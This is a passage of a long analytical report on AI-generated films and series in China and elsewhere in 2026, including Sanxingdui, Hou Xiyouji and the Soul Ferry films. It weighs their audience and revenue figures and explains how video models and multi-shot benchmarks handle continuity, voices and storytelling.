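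Most of those 208 would find few viewers. 新浪剧评社's *AI短剧1000部仅出1部爆款，0.47%破亿率背后行业正在经历什么？* (2026) reports that of about 221,900 AI micro-dramas released in the first half of the year, 1,055 passed 100 million plays. That is 0.47 per cent, or one in 210, rather than the one in 1,000 given in the headline. At that rate, a studio with average luck would get about one such hit from 208 attempts, but Bona had only one attempt.

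A hundred million plays is also less than it sounds. If the count adds up all the episodes, a 60-episode series needs an average of fewer than 1.7 million plays per episode to reach it, and one viewer can account for 60 plays. The short drama that came before *Sanxingdui* would count as a hit by this measure, yet it brought the film few ticket buyers.

The supply of AI dramas probably reflects what is easy to copy more than what viewers enjoy, since so many titles are similar and so few are hits. The association found that nearly 90 per cent of AI micro-dramas in the second quarter imitated live action, and that most of these copied genres already popular in dramas with human actors. 月狐数据's *2026年Q2移动互联网 行业数据研究报告* (2026) put photorealistic AI dramas at 70.6 per cent of new dramas on Douyin.

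*Wanyao Tulu Zhuan*, one of the largest successes, is an AI-made fantasy in comic-book style about Jiang Yuechu, who fights demons in Tang dynasty China. 新华网's *国产AI漫剧走出手机小屏登上影院大银幕* (2026) reports that it began on the short-drama app Hongguo in March and had more than 1,200 episodes and 10 billion plays by November, or about 8 million plays per episode. A small animation company in Guizhou adapts it from an online novel, so a writer had worked out the characters and at least some of the plot before the company generated anything.

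### A series on national television

*Hou Xiyouji* ("Later Journey to the West"), an AI-made television series, began on 31 August 2026 in prime time on Hunan TV, a provincial channel available throughout China, and on the streaming service Mango TV. It has 30 episodes of 40 minutes, 20 hours in all, made without actors or cameras. The series adapts a seventeenth-century sequel to *Journey to the West*, the novel about the Monkey King that nearly everyone in China knows.

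According to 北京日报's *AI长剧首次登陆卫视黄金档，为何盯上西游IP？* (2026), the claim that the series led the provincial channels in its slot comes from Hunan TV's own data and concerns real-time ratings on the first night. 新浪剧评社's *《后西游记》人物排行榜* (2026) reports that the rating, as measured by the ratings company Kuyun, peaked at 0.3384 per cent, with a market share of 1.7862 per cent. A rating normally measures the share of all households in the sample, while market share counts only those watching television at the time, so more than 98 per cent of those watching had something else on. First place among provincial channels is a good result for an experiment, but the comparison leaves out the national broadcaster, CCTV.

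There is less evidence of how the series held up after its premiere. On 8 September, 经济日报's *AI长剧首播，影视赛道变局几何* (2026) still cited the first night's ranking. A day later, 经济观察报's *AI长剧登陆卫视黄金档，《后西游记》导演幕后揭秘* (2026) reported that the series had passed 200 million plays on Mango TV, up from 4.24 million after two hours. People clearly kept starting episodes after the premiere, but a play count doesn't show how many they finished. In November the People's Daily complained about disappointing AI "firsts" without naming any titles, but *Hou Xiyouji*, promoted as the first long AI drama, fits the description.

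The early reviews were poor. 介心 (2026), in *首部AI长剧《后西游记》上黄金档*, an essay on the business site Huxiu, judged the series a milestone but a failure as drama. Many viewers took it for a cartoon. Others found the acting emotionless, or complained that the makers had added a far-fetched massacre by an ox demon and lost the novel's satire of religious and social order. Some quoted the old saying about a man who buys a jewel box and gives back the pearl. 介心 still thought the visuals acceptable and the choice of story clever, since nobody knows exactly how a demon's face should move.

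People made much the same complaints about *Sanxingdui*, that the visuals were better than the acting and the plot. Yet *Hou Xiyouji* found viewers, which makes it harder to blame *Sanxingdui*'s empty seats on storytelling alone. Viewers could try *Hou Xiyouji* for free on television, and the Monkey King had been famous for four centuries.

北京日报 reports that shares in Mango's parent company rose by the daily limit within 16 minutes of the market opening on 31 August, many hours before the first episode. 介心 argues that investors were valuing the ability to make long dramas cheaply, not this particular drama. 新浪剧评社 puts the drama's cost at 900,000 yuan per episode, or 22,500 yuan a minute. That is less than a quarter of what *Sanxingdui* probably cost per minute, but more than 50 times 巨日禄AI's figure for micro-dramas.

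### Features on a streaming service

The best financial results for long AI-made stories come from iQiyi, one of China's main video platforms. 智东西 reported that iQiyi planned to release more than 40 AI-generated films in 2026 and then make half of its new film projects with AI. The first, *Qitan*, appeared in July. *中国首部AI电影长片上线爱奇艺 片长超60分钟获网络剧片发行许可证* (王, 2026) reports that it ran for over an hour and had a licence for online release, which is separate from the permit cinemas require.

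By mid-November, iQiyi had released nearly 20 AI films that qualified for a special subsidy, according to 北京商报's *爱奇艺延长AIGC电影分账补贴至2027年6月 持续支持AI精品影视创作* (2026). That was about half the number planned for the year, although iQiyi may have released other AI films that did not qualify. Another nine features were in development.

Three of the films continue *Soul Ferry*, a popular Chinese supernatural series. The first two went online on 22 August, and by 1 September their revenue share, the money the platform credits to a film's makers, had passed 6 million yuan (吴, 2026, *《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”AIGC网络故事片分账票房破600万*). By mid-November the three together had passed 14 million yuan. Each had recovered its production cost in its first week, so the first two together probably cost less than 6 million yuan.

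The three *Soul Ferry* films earned their makers an average of about 4.7 million yuan each, none of it from cinema tickets. *Sanxingdui* had grossed about 1.85 million yuan by 18 November, according to 大众新闻. At 34 per cent of that, the producers' side would have received about 630,000 yuan, less than a seventh of the *Soul Ferry* average.

But iQiyi pays generously. For a film it shows exclusively, the makers receive 80 per cent of the income up to 1 million yuan, 100 per cent between 1 million and 5 million, and 120 per cent above that. The subsidy adds a further 20 per cent for AI-generated films until the end of June 2027. If each rate applies only to its own band, the makers of an exclusive AI film that brings in 4 million yuan get 800,000 yuan for the first million and 3 million for the rest. The subsidy raises this from 3.8 million to 4.56 million, which is more than the film earned.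 iQiyi may think this worthwhile while it builds up a catalogue, but it makes the *Soul Ferry* results better evidence of viewing than of a business that could survive without support.

People also did more of the work in these films than the label "AI-generated" suggests. According to 紫牛新闻's *从《奇谭》到“灵魂摆渡”，AIGC网络故事片持续上新* (2026), the films had a credited writer and director, and the three lead actors of the original series licensed their faces and recorded the voices. The team also used motion transfer, which gives a generated character the movements of a real person. Fans could see younger versions of characters they already liked, voiced by the original actors. The characters in *Sanxingdui* were new to viewers, and some had synthetic voices.

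北京商报 lists three other subsidised films, including one whose title translates roughly as "Giant Snake Invades the Sports School", but doesn't report their income. Companies tend to publicise their successes, so the typical iQiyi film has probably done worse than *Soul Ferry*.

Outside China, the feature-length *Odysseus: The Fall* is a longer test of audience interest than Musk's episode, and viewers have to pay to rent it. Services rarely publish rental sales, so it is hard to find out how many people have done so. 智东西 reports that Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors in July that nearly 300 titles on the service had used generative AI somewhere in their production. Most of those are presumably ordinary films and series with some AI-generated material, so we can't infer from their popularity whether audiences will accept a generated cast.

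### Two other films in Chinese cinemas

*Tuan Yuan Ling*, the cartoon about two pandas and a family reunion across the Taiwan Strait, is the strangest case. Its total of 15 million yuan is 242 times its first-day takings of 62,000 yuan, a very unusual ratio for a film that wasn't an internet joke. Both figures come from the 智东西 article that inflated the first-day takings of *Niu Lai*, so they may be wrong too. But the same ten-thousandfold error can't explain the ratio. If the first-day figure were inflated that much, the real amount would be 6.2 yuan, less than the price of a ticket. If only the total were inflated, the film would have made less in its whole run than on its first day.

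At 30 yuan a ticket, the reported figures imply that the film sold roughly 2,000 tickets on its first day and 500,000 altogether. It opened on a Saturday, so families waiting for the weekend can't fully explain the later growth. Group bookings by schools or official bodies would produce this pattern, and the subject would suit them, but 智东西 reports only the two totals, not who bought the tickets. Without that breakdown, the 15 million yuan in ticket sales is weak evidence that the public chose to see an AI-made film.

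The other film, *Yunzhou Yike*, is better documented. It is a spin-off from *Wanyao Tulu Zhuan* in which Jiang Yuechu lands, without any of her powers, in a world of neon and machines. 大众新闻 gives its running time as 109 minutes and 新华网 as 120. It reached cinemas in more than 200 cities on 20 November, four weeks after *Sanxingdui*, and tickets cost 30 to 35 yuan. It has no screening permit because cinemas showed it as a special event rather than a general release.

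Fans had to book through a system that the state-owned China Film Group also uses for football matches and old films. A screening went ahead only if enough people signed up. By the day before the opening, a reporter from 大众新闻 had counted 68 confirmed screenings for 20 November in Shanghai, 55 in Chengdu, 46 in Hangzhou and six in Jinan. Fans in other places asked in the comments on the booking page why their city had none.

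This method prevents empty halls but doesn't create more demand. People in the industry told 大众新闻 that the film cost a few million yuan and had to gross more than 10 million to recover it. At 30 yuan a ticket, that means about 330,000 people, or more than 16 full 100-seat halls in each of the 200 cities. Even if those 175 screenings had all sold out 100-seat halls, they would have drawn 17,500 people, about 5 per cent of the target. The bookings show that some fans of an AI-made character will pay to see her in a cinema, but not yet that there are enough of them to cover the film's cost. Luo Xuanyou, the company's animation director, told 新华网 that the main purpose was to give something back to those fans.

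### Time that cannot be paused

The People's Daily commentary on *Sanxingdui*, which 齐鲁晚报 reprinted, explains why success on phones might not carry over to cinemas. Chinese companies release more than 10,000 AI comic dramas a month, so viewers can see another spectacular image almost for free. On a phone, they can pause, speed up or swipe away. In a cinema, they can't pause or speed up the film, and leaving early wastes the ticket money. The film therefore has to reward continuous viewing, with scenes that prepare for later ones and an ending that resolves what the opening set up. The commentary criticizes *Sanxingdui* for bringing the habits of short drama into the cinema, and quotes a viewer who compared it to several groups' homework stuck together.

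This is a convincing standard for judging a feature. It explains why the symbols that never reappear in *Sanxingdui* matter more in a 100-minute film than they would in a three-minute episode. 石 similarly argues that a large screen magnifies technical faults and a long film gives viewers more time to notice them. But the argument can't explain why the halls were empty on the first day, before people had seen the film.

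People booked *Yunzhou Yike* without having seen it because they knew Jiang Yuechu from eight months of free episodes and wanted to watch more of her with other people. *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (Lang, 2026) compares *Sanxingdui* with *Niu Lai*, which sold far more tickets to people who expected a muddle and came to laugh at it together. The People's Daily says a cinema ticket must buy something that a phone can't provide. For both audiences, that was the company of other viewers rather than a carefully constructed plot.

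The contrast with phones is also overstated. Viewers can swipe away from *Wanyao Tulu Zhuan* at any moment, but it probably wouldn't have reached 1,200 episodes if nobody cared what happened next. The *Soul Ferry* films are over an hour long, and people watched them on a service that let them pause. *Hou Xiyouji* aired on broadcast television, where viewers couldn't pause it but could change the channel for free. Paying in advance for a particular film seems to be a bigger obstacle than sitting through it.

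Nearly all the successes also had characters or a story world that the audience already knew, such as *Soul Ferry*, the Monkey King or famous pandas. *Sanxingdui* had a famous archaeological site, but its short drama was about an alien invasion and gave viewers no reason to wonder what happened to Xi Ling. Familiarity is only a likely explanation, because most of these works were also free or part of a streaming service, and the thousands of AI dramas that failed must include plenty of familiar titles. Bona may be drawing a different lesson, about how its films should look. Two of the next three AI features that 紫牛新闻 says Bona is planning are described as animation, and one of those two comes from Chinese mythology.

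| Work or format | Length | Price to the viewer | Human part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI micro-dramas in general | Episodes of a few minutes | Often free, with adverts or membership | Small teams, six people in one example | 0.47% of titles from the first half of 2026 passed 100 million plays |
| *Wanyao Tulu Zhuan* | More than 1,200 short episodes | Usually free | Online novel, small animation company | More than 10 billion plays |
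| *Hou Xiyouji* | 30 episodes of 40 minutes | Free on television | Classic novel and a director, no actors | First among provincial channels on its first night; 200 million plays by 9 September |
| *Soul Ferry* films | Three films of over an hour | Streaming on iQiyi | Writer, director, original actors' voices and licensed faces | More than 14 million yuan in revenue share |
| *Odysseus: The Fall* | 135 minutes | $9.99 to rent | London production company | Sales unknown |
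| *Tuan Yuan Ling* | Feature | Cinema ticket | Unclear | About 15 million yuan, buyers unclear |
| *Yunzhou Yike* | 109 or 120 minutes | 30 to 35 yuan | Same company as *Wanyao Tulu Zhuan* | 175 screenings confirmed in four cities for the first day |
| *Sanxingdui* | 100 minutes | About 30 yuan | Nearly 100 people, no actors on screen | About 1.85 million yuan by 18 November |

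## How well can video models keep a story together from shot to shot?

A micro-drama episode can be short enough that viewers don't notice continuity errors, such as a wet coat that is dry in a later shot, but *Sanxingdui* had to keep the same characters consistent across about 2,000 shots. How well the tools can do this matters for the storytelling explanation, because the video model may have caused some of the faults that critics blamed on the script, such as the missing journey to the snow-covered mountain.

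### How a model makes a clip

Video contains too much data for a model to work on directly. Five seconds of 720p video at 24 frames a second has 120 frames, or about 110 million pixels. Developers therefore train a program called an encoder to compress video into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent representation, and a decoder to turn those numbers back into frames. In a common arrangement, each piece of the compressed video represents a square of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames, which reduces the five-second clip to 108,000 pieces.

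The model works mainly by removing noise. In training, developers add random numbers to compressed videos until little of the picture is left, and a neural network learns to remove them. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over a few dozen steps. Researchers call this diffusion. The early steps mostly settle where things are and how they move, and the later ones fill in details such as the knit of a cardigan. At every step, the network also uses numerical versions of the written prompt and any reference pictures, which steer the result towards, say, a woman at a kitchen table. The decoder then produces the frames.

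Most current video models use a kind of network called a transformer, which compares the pieces of its input with one another. This operation, called attention, lets a cardigan in the fourth second of a video match the one in the first. *GroundShot* (2026), a paper on long video, says such models can already produce photorealistic single shots, but that consistency across several shots remains an open problem.

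Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce a different woman each time. Users of Google's Veo model can set a "seed", a number that controls the randomness, but the company's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* says this only slightly improves the chance of getting the same result twice.

According to xAI's *Video Generation*, the current version of Grok Imagine first turns a text prompt into a still picture and then animates it, without returning the still to the user. Filmmakers who want to check Penelope's face before paying for the animation have to make the picture separately and upload it.

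### What length costs

A 100-minute film is 1,200 times as long as a five-second clip, so it has 1,200 times as many pieces. If the network compares every piece with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so the film needs 1.44 million times as many. If the clip's comparisons took one minute, the film's would take 1.44 million minutes, or 1,000 days.

Generating 1,200 separate five-second clips would take 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. This saves time by leaving out all comparisons between clips, which would have kept the cardigan the same throughout the film. Most continuity methods restore a small number of these comparisons.

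The number of comparisons a video model makes grows with the square of the clip's length, so doubling a clip from 15 to 30 seconds means four times as many. Total computing rises somewhat less steeply, because the work in other parts of the network grows only in proportion to the length and many models skip some comparisons. Both grow more slowly than the exponential rise 王 describes in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次视频生成时长升至30秒*.

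Short clips, however, are cheap. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* lists prices from $0.08 a second for its main video model. At that rate, generating a 100-minute film once would cost $480, and the seven-minute *Odyssey* about $34. Generating every second of the longer film 100 times would cost $48,000, around 3 per cent of the $1.5 million that *Sanxingdui* probably cost. Bona used other, earlier models, so its bill was different. But at these prices, checking and choosing clips could easily cost more than generating them.

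### Continuing from the last frame

The simplest way to make a longer clip is to give the model the end of a short one and have it continue. xAI's *Video Extension* describes a tool that starts from the last frame of a clip of up to 15 seconds and adds up to 10 more seconds. Veo can extend an eight-second clip by seven seconds up to 20 times, for a total of 148 seconds.

A clip's last frame contains little of what came before it. If the woman in the hall has her back to the camera when the clip ends, the model has no face to copy and may give her a different one when she turns round. Errors also build up. If her nose comes out slightly too broad in the first extension, the second starts from the broad nose and may broaden it further. *CaT-Movie* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in long films stitched together from separately generated segments, where both the characters'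 looks and the story drift.

Google has reduced this problem in a newer model, which TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* (2026) dates to 27 August. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* explains that the model analyses up to ten seconds of earlier video when it extends a clip, while previous models used only the final second. Ten seconds will often include the woman's face. But the whole video can't be longer than 40 seconds, so this doesn't help with a character who returns after half an hour.

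Extending a clip also reduces its sharpness. Both Grok Imagine and Veo limit extended clips to 720p, which has fewer than half the pixels of 1080p. The difference matters little on a phone but could matter on a cinema screen.

### Pictures of faces and places

Filmmakers can instead attach the same pictures of a character, costume or room to every request. Each clip then starts from the original picture, not from a copy in the previous clip, so errors are less likely to accumulate.

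In a common version of this method, filmmakers make the first frame of every shot as a still and check it before animating it. The *Sanxingdui* team used its 1.2 million base images as material of this kind. That is about 600 for every shot in the film, though many must have belonged to versions the team later dropped.

*Mise-en-Video* (2026) points out that the method guarantees consistency only between the first frames. If a shot opens on the brother's wet back and he then turns round, the model has to invent his face. According to *Memento* (2026), clips made from separate stills are also only weakly connected, which often leads to stiff transitions and drifting details. Some models now let users specify later frames as well. Grok Imagine accepts a first frame, a last frame and up to four in between, but someone has to make and check each of those pictures too.

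*GroundShot* describes a problem with generating shots in story order: the system may take its reference image of a character from an early shot where the image is poor, which can damage every later shot that depends on it. The paper proposes first generating the shots most likely to show each person or object clearly, then using only the reliable images from them to guide the other shots. The shots are put back into story order at the end.

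Reference images help least when something is supposed to change. A picture of a dry coat tends to produce a dry coat, so if it rains in the story, the filmmakers need a second picture of the coat wet. They also need a record of which shots come after the rain, which a script supervisor would keep on a film set. The *Sanxingdui* team mostly avoided this work by not changing the characters' clothes.

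### Memory, and several shots at once

Researchers have tried to automate that record. Memory-driven methods, as *CineDance* (2026) calls them, store information from earlier shots and use it to guide the next. *Memento* warns that the details that identify a character can be diluted or overwritten as a video goes on. Its system therefore searches separately for what a character looks like and for what has just happened. It also trains the model to reconstruct the character from memory while generating the next shot, which makes the memory more likely to retain the face.

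Lu and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China, divide the work between a planner and a renderer. The planner, a language model, expands a request into a storyboard. Ordinary code keeps the storyboard up to date from shot to shot and selects earlier frames that show the right people. The renderer uses those frames and follows only the text for the current shot, so a description of the kitchen doesn't affect a shot set in the street. In terms of the earlier calculation, the system restores some of the missing comparisons without making all of them.

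Lu and colleagues also had to build their own training data, because good public examples of multi-shot video are scarce. They collected more than 350,000 film shots, the number that 175 films the length of *Sanxingdui* would contain, and labelled people, objects and changes of state. The labels for changes of state matter for the coat, because a model has to learn that it is the same coat but is now wet.

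A more direct approach is to generate several shots in a single pass, so that the network compares pieces on both sides of a cut. According to *Memento*, however, memory and computing needs rise quickly with the number of shots. *Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (2026) tries to improve on this approach with a system called MovieGrid, which splits a story into short chunks and arranges them side by side in one picture, like a wall of security monitors. The model generates the whole grid at once, with information passing between the chunks, and software then plays them one after another. Each chunk contains fewer cuts, so the movement inside it is easier to keep smooth. The grid still has to fit into one pass, which limits the number of chunks.

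### What the makers offered in late 2026

Video models improved considerably in the months before the two works came out. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, with a maximum clip length of 30 seconds, up from 15. 杨 (2026) reported in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* that Kling 4.0 reached the same length on 15 October. Kong's figure of 15 seconds for Kling presumably refers to the previous version.

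| Model | Longest clip in one go | Extension | Reference material | Clips needed for 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 8 seconds | Up to 148 seconds, at 720p | 3 images | 750 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 15 seconds | 2 to 10 seconds more, with an older model, at up to 720p | 14 images, 3 voices | 400 |
| Kling 4.0 | 30 seconds | Up to 2 minutes | 15 items, of which at most 10 images | 200 |
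| Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | Repeated, to several minutes | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio clips | 200 |

Vidu, which was used for the final version of *Sanxingdui*, probably generates 15-second clips, since Kong gave that length for most Chinese models. The table's clip length and reference limits for Grok come from documents the company updated in November, so the *Odyssey* team may not have had all of those features in October. In *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*, Loupia (2026) already contrasted 15-second clips with Musk's promise of a full-length film.

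A longer clip can contain one long shot or several short ones. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, tested one long shot on Kling 4.0. The blogger supplied one picture of a man and one of a city, and asked for a shot of more than 20 seconds in which thugs chase the man through the streets and he knocks over a fruit stall. The result was good enough that a cardboard box gave way when the man landed on it. The blogger concluded that 30 seconds is getting close to a complete scene, but that randomness remains a problem however strong the models become.

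That test is relevant to Kong's explanation for the missing journey in *Sanxingdui*, that travel is too hard to generate. By mid-October a single clip could show a man running through a city. But Kling 4.0 came out eight days before the film, far too late for the team to rework the story around it. Kong's explanation will be weaker for a film that starts production now.

The second possibility matters more for films that cut often. At *Sanxingdui*'s average of three seconds a shot, a 30-second clip would contain ten shots, and the model would have to keep the characters consistent across nine cuts. ByteDance says Seedance 2.5 can organise several connected shots within one clip and keep the main subject stable across them. Kling has offered control over individual shots in a storyboard since version 3.0, according to *Découpage* (2026), a paper on directing long videos. According to Veo's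 documentation, the model can't yet refer to or reason across several videos.

Even with ten shots in each clip, a 100-minute film needs 200 clips, and people have to match them. 石 wrote the day after *Sanxingdui* opened that models still produce short pieces, and that arranging many shots into a long film with a rhythm still has to be done in the creative and production process.

### What happens at the first cut?

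Researchers compare models using benchmarks, giving each model the same prompts and scoring the results. Many early video benchmarks covered only single shots, but several newer ones test what happens across a cut.

*PersonaShot* (2026), a benchmark from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and Zhejiang University, tests whether a human character stays consistent. It contains about 1,000 multi-shot segments and 16 measures covering physical continuity, emotional development and film-editing conventions. It evaluates video within each shot, across each cut and over the whole sequence. The scores come from small AI evaluators, each trained for one measure and adjusted to agree with human experts. The benchmark found a clear gap between how good the models' pictures look and how well the narrative continues from shot to shot.

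This result is very close to the storytelling gap described in the Global Times headline, and it comes from a test unrelated to Musk, ticket prices or archaeology. It supports the idea that current models are better at pictures than at sequences, but it concerns continuity in short segments, which is only one part of telling a story.

*CAST-Bench* (2026) tested the video models Seedance 2.0, Kling 3.0 and Wan 2.7 with prompts that asked for between one and nine shots. Seedance scored highest at every number of shots, followed by Wan and then Kling. All three models' scores fell most between one shot and two, then went up and down by smaller amounts.

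The scores didn't fall steadily as the number of shots grew, which they should have done if accumulating errors were the main cause. This suggests that the cut itself causes most of the loss, at least up to nine shots, which would last 27 seconds at *Sanxingdui*'s pace. A model continuing a shot can work from the previous frame, but after a cut to a new angle it has to redraw everything. Accumulating errors may still cause most of the loss over hundreds of shots, but this test can't show whether they do.

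There are two reasons to be cautious about the drop. *CAST-Bench* mainly tests whether each sound comes from the right source, so its score combines sound with faces and movement. It also tested versions of Seedance and Kling that their makers have since replaced with ones they advertise as having smoother transitions.

The automatic scores seem fairly reliable. Three people rated each video, and *CAST-Bench* compared their ranking with the automatic one. The agreement was 0.833 for single shots and 0.784 for multiple shots, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

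A model can also get a good continuity score by hardly changing anything. If a video cuts from a woman at a table to nearly the same view of the woman at the table, her face and cardigan will match very well. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues count consistency only when a cut moves to a new camera position. *Sanxingdui* would likewise have gained points on a simple continuity score for the unchanging spacesuit that its reviewers disliked.

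*MSBench* (2026) points out another limitation, that a single similarity score for a whole video can't show which shot or cut went wrong. Two other recent benchmarks cover sound and the language of cinema, and one uses shot lists taken from real films, but neither explicitly measures when a shot changes or what kind of transition joins it to the next. *MSBench* checks whether a video follows the requested shot plan. The timing of cuts is a large part of pacing, and one of 新周刊's complaints about *Sanxingdui* was its even cutting. An editor can easily correct bad timing between clips, but has less freedom when the model has placed the cuts within a clip.

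The gap between AI-generated and human-made film is harder to measure. An actor's face stays the same across a cut, so in principle a human-made film should score as well on identity over two shots as over one. An automatic score might still fall, because the same face looks very different in profile and from the front. Running scenes from human-made films through the same scoring programs would show how much of the drop for AI video comes from the models and how much from the measurement.

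### Voices and faces

Earlier systems often made a silent clip and added the sound afterwards. *Découpage* describes newer models that remove noise from picture and sound together, which allows lip movements to match speech. Veo 3 works on compressed versions of both at the same time, while Seedance 1.5 Pro has a separate branch for each and passes information between them. According to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on the successor to Seedance 1.5 Pro, the new model can produce background audio, sound effects and a character's narration at once.

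A character's voice, like a face, can change from clip to clip without a shared reference, which would explain the shifting accents in the *Odyssey* episode. xAI now lets users assign preset voices to up to three speakers in a clip, but only in the mode that uses reference material. That mode is limited to 720p, while clips made from text alone can reach 1080p.

Model makers are also working on how characters deliver their lines. Kling promises closer lip matching and more lifelike characters in its announcement, reproduced in *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026). It also lists accents that include Sichuanese, Cantonese, and American, British and Indian English. Google says it fully supports only English in Veo and has not evaluated other languages.

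A line can sound as if someone is reading it aloud even when the lip movements are correct and the accent is steady. One likely reason is that the prompt gives the model little information. Google's guide tells users to put dialogue in quotation marks, and in its example one person murmurs a line and another whispers "excitedly". An actor would also know that the character lied in the previous scene and is afraid of waking the guards. A filmmaker could write all that into the prompt, but a model trained on many recordings will probably still tend towards a typical excited whisper.

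Clip length makes this worse. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an eight-second clip fits about 20 words, a 15-second clip 37 and a 30-second clip 75. A two-minute quarrel would take 15 Veo clips or four Kling clips. If filmmakers generate each speech separately, the second character can't interrupt or flinch while the first is speaking. Alexander noticed this effect in the *Odyssey*, where characters stand rigid until their turn to speak. Longer clips with several speakers should help, because the model generates their performances together.

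Dubbing normally happens after the picture is made, so a frightened voice can come from a body that is breathing calmly. That may be part of what went wrong in the dagger scene in *Sanxingdui*.

A video model generates facial expressions the same way it generates the folds in a curtain, by producing what usually goes with the words in the prompt. Words such as "terrified" or "calm" describe extremes better than the expressions between them. It is much harder to describe the face of a woman who is angry with her brother and hiding it from him. This may be why 新周刊 found two main expressions in *Sanxingdui* and pressed lips for everything else.

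A recording can supply what a written prompt leaves out. Kling accepts video as a reference for a performance, including its movements, and the *Soul Ferry* team transferred real people's movements to its characters. An actor, or the director filming on a phone, can play the angry sister, and the model can transfer that performance to a different body. The filmmakers then need someone who can act, which reduces the saving.

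Acting is also hard to score. In *CAST-Bench*, automatic scores agreed well with people's judgments on whether the right character was speaking (0.872), but less well on whether a sound came from the right source (0.767) and whether movement was plausible (0.602).

### What the scores leave out

Models have largely solved realism in a single shot. In August, TechRepublic took for granted that AI video can produce impressive clips, and reviewers who disliked the *Odyssey* episode still admired some of its sailing shots. The remaining flaws are mainly in physical action. ByteDance admits that Seedance 2.5 has room to improve on complex movement and on interactions between several subjects. Those include sword fights and the hug that the *Sanxingdui* team had to cut from its script.

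Continuity is improving quickly. In 2026 two leading models doubled their clip length, and Google's model began using ten seconds of earlier video instead of one. *PersonaShot* and *CAST-Bench* still found clear losses of continuity across cuts, though the models they tested may already be out of date.

The benchmarks barely measure whether viewers want to know what happens next. *MSVBench* (2026) sorts video benchmarks by whether they measure visual quality, the match between the video and the story or prompt, consistency, or the quality of movement. Matching the story here means following the script. A model that faithfully films Cancong giving up the power source without hesitating would score well, even though his lack of hesitation ruins the scene.

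*MuSS* (2026) also argues that existing benchmarks don't adequately measure storytelling. Its replacement uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, along with specialised programs for tasks such as finding cuts and tracking objects. Such tools could in principle detect that a symbol from the bronzes never reappears, but they are less suited to judging whether viewers would have enjoyed recognising it.

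Developers also train models towards qualities they can score. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a reward model, a program that scores clips during training so that the generator learns to make better ones. According to the report, the reward model improved the movement, the look of the picture and the fidelity of the sound. Those are reasonable aims for clips of a few seconds, which have hardly any plot.

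ByteDance's own example of storytelling in Seedance 2.5 shows the difference between the two meanings of "story". The company says the model can take a story through setup, development, turning points and resolution in 30 seconds. In its first demonstration, a singer adjusts her earpiece, walks down a corridor, meets her dancers and steps on to the stage in front of a cheering crowd. The clip is demanding because the model has to keep her looking the same from the dressing room to the arena in one unbroken shot. But nothing stands in her way, so a viewer has no reason to wonder whether she will reach the stage.

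A second demonstration has more of a plot. A boy with a football runs off an underground train, a man chases him through the street and catches him, and the man's anger fades when he sees the boy's face. Someone at ByteDance wrote each of these events into the prompt.

Researchers could test interest more directly by letting people stop a film whenever they liked and recording when they did.

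## Did the weak stories come from the AI or from the people using it?

Whether Cancong hesitates before giving up the power source in *Sanxingdui* depends on the script, not on the quality of the video model. If people made decisions like that one, the plot is evidence about those people and how they worked, and poor evidence of what AI can write.

石 reported that the makers say people decided the "direction" of the script, which leaves open whether an AI wrote some of it. A writer could decide that an astronaut teaches a boy to cast bronze, then ask a language model, a program that generates text, for the dialogue. Bona also had a reason to stress the human part, because some people thought an AI film ought to be free. Jiang answered them by telling 七七 that the film was not made with one click.

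Even less is known about who wrote the *Odyssey* episode. The announcement names a director and a studio but no writer, so Dev Walker, Grok or somebody at Wonder Studios could have written the narration. Until the makers say who wrote it, the script isn't evidence about AI writing either.

### The people Bona could find

When the project began, Quji could hardly find anyone to hire. She told 七七 that film professionals at the time wouldn't use AI, while AI engineers had no film experience. She looked for people who knew one field and loved the other, and also recruited from games, art and screenwriting. Jiang came to think this was not enough, because liking films doesn't teach anyone how to pace a scene or connect it to the next. He wanted technicians who could think like directors. Some of the people Bona trained soon left to run AI work at other companies.

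Jiang, Bona's chief executive, also thinks Chinese cinema is short of writers and directors as well as money. On the morning of the interview, he came across an 18-episode AI drama on his phone and watched four or five episodes in a row. He thought the shots were unprofessional, but the story kept him watching. He now looks for people who make short videos and can tell a story, and plans to teach them to make features. This suggests that he sees storytelling as the scarcer skill.

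王 reports that the budget went mainly on computing, repeated versions and retouching by hand. The script isn't on that list, but scripts cost little compared with a film set, so its absence doesn't show how much care the writers took. Still, 浙江宣传 argues that a company selling "the first AI film" will tend to put its effort into showing off the tool, and two years of upgrading shots fit that description fairly well.

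Another short film, *Paizi*, makes it harder to blame AI alone for the weak stories. Its creator, DiDi_OK, told 新周刊 about making it alone with AI. It runs for 7 minutes 45 seconds, slightly longer than the *Odyssey* episode, and cost 50,000 to 60,000 yuan. DiDi_OK generated more than 3,000 attempts for the most difficult continuous sequence. The film had tens of millions of plays and won a million-yuan prize from the video site Bilibili. One patient person could hold an audience for that long with generated pictures, although plays and prizes don't measure plot and the film may be an exception among thousands.

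DiDi_OK thinks some limits remain even for skilled filmmakers. He compares AI video to artificial meat, which may taste almost right, though everyone eating it knows it is fake. He thinks viewers' tolerance for fakery limits the length of an AI film more than the technology does. If so, a good writer would help *Sanxingdui* less than Feng supposes.

### Pictures before plot

The People's Daily blamed the order in which the team worked. Its commentary, which 齐鲁晚报 reprinted on 10 November, cites the makers as saying that the team first generated a large number of images and then worked part of the story back from them. 文汇网 had reported the same thing six days earlier, also crediting the makers. Neither article names the speaker or the interview. "Part of the story" could mean the trip to Egypt or half the film.

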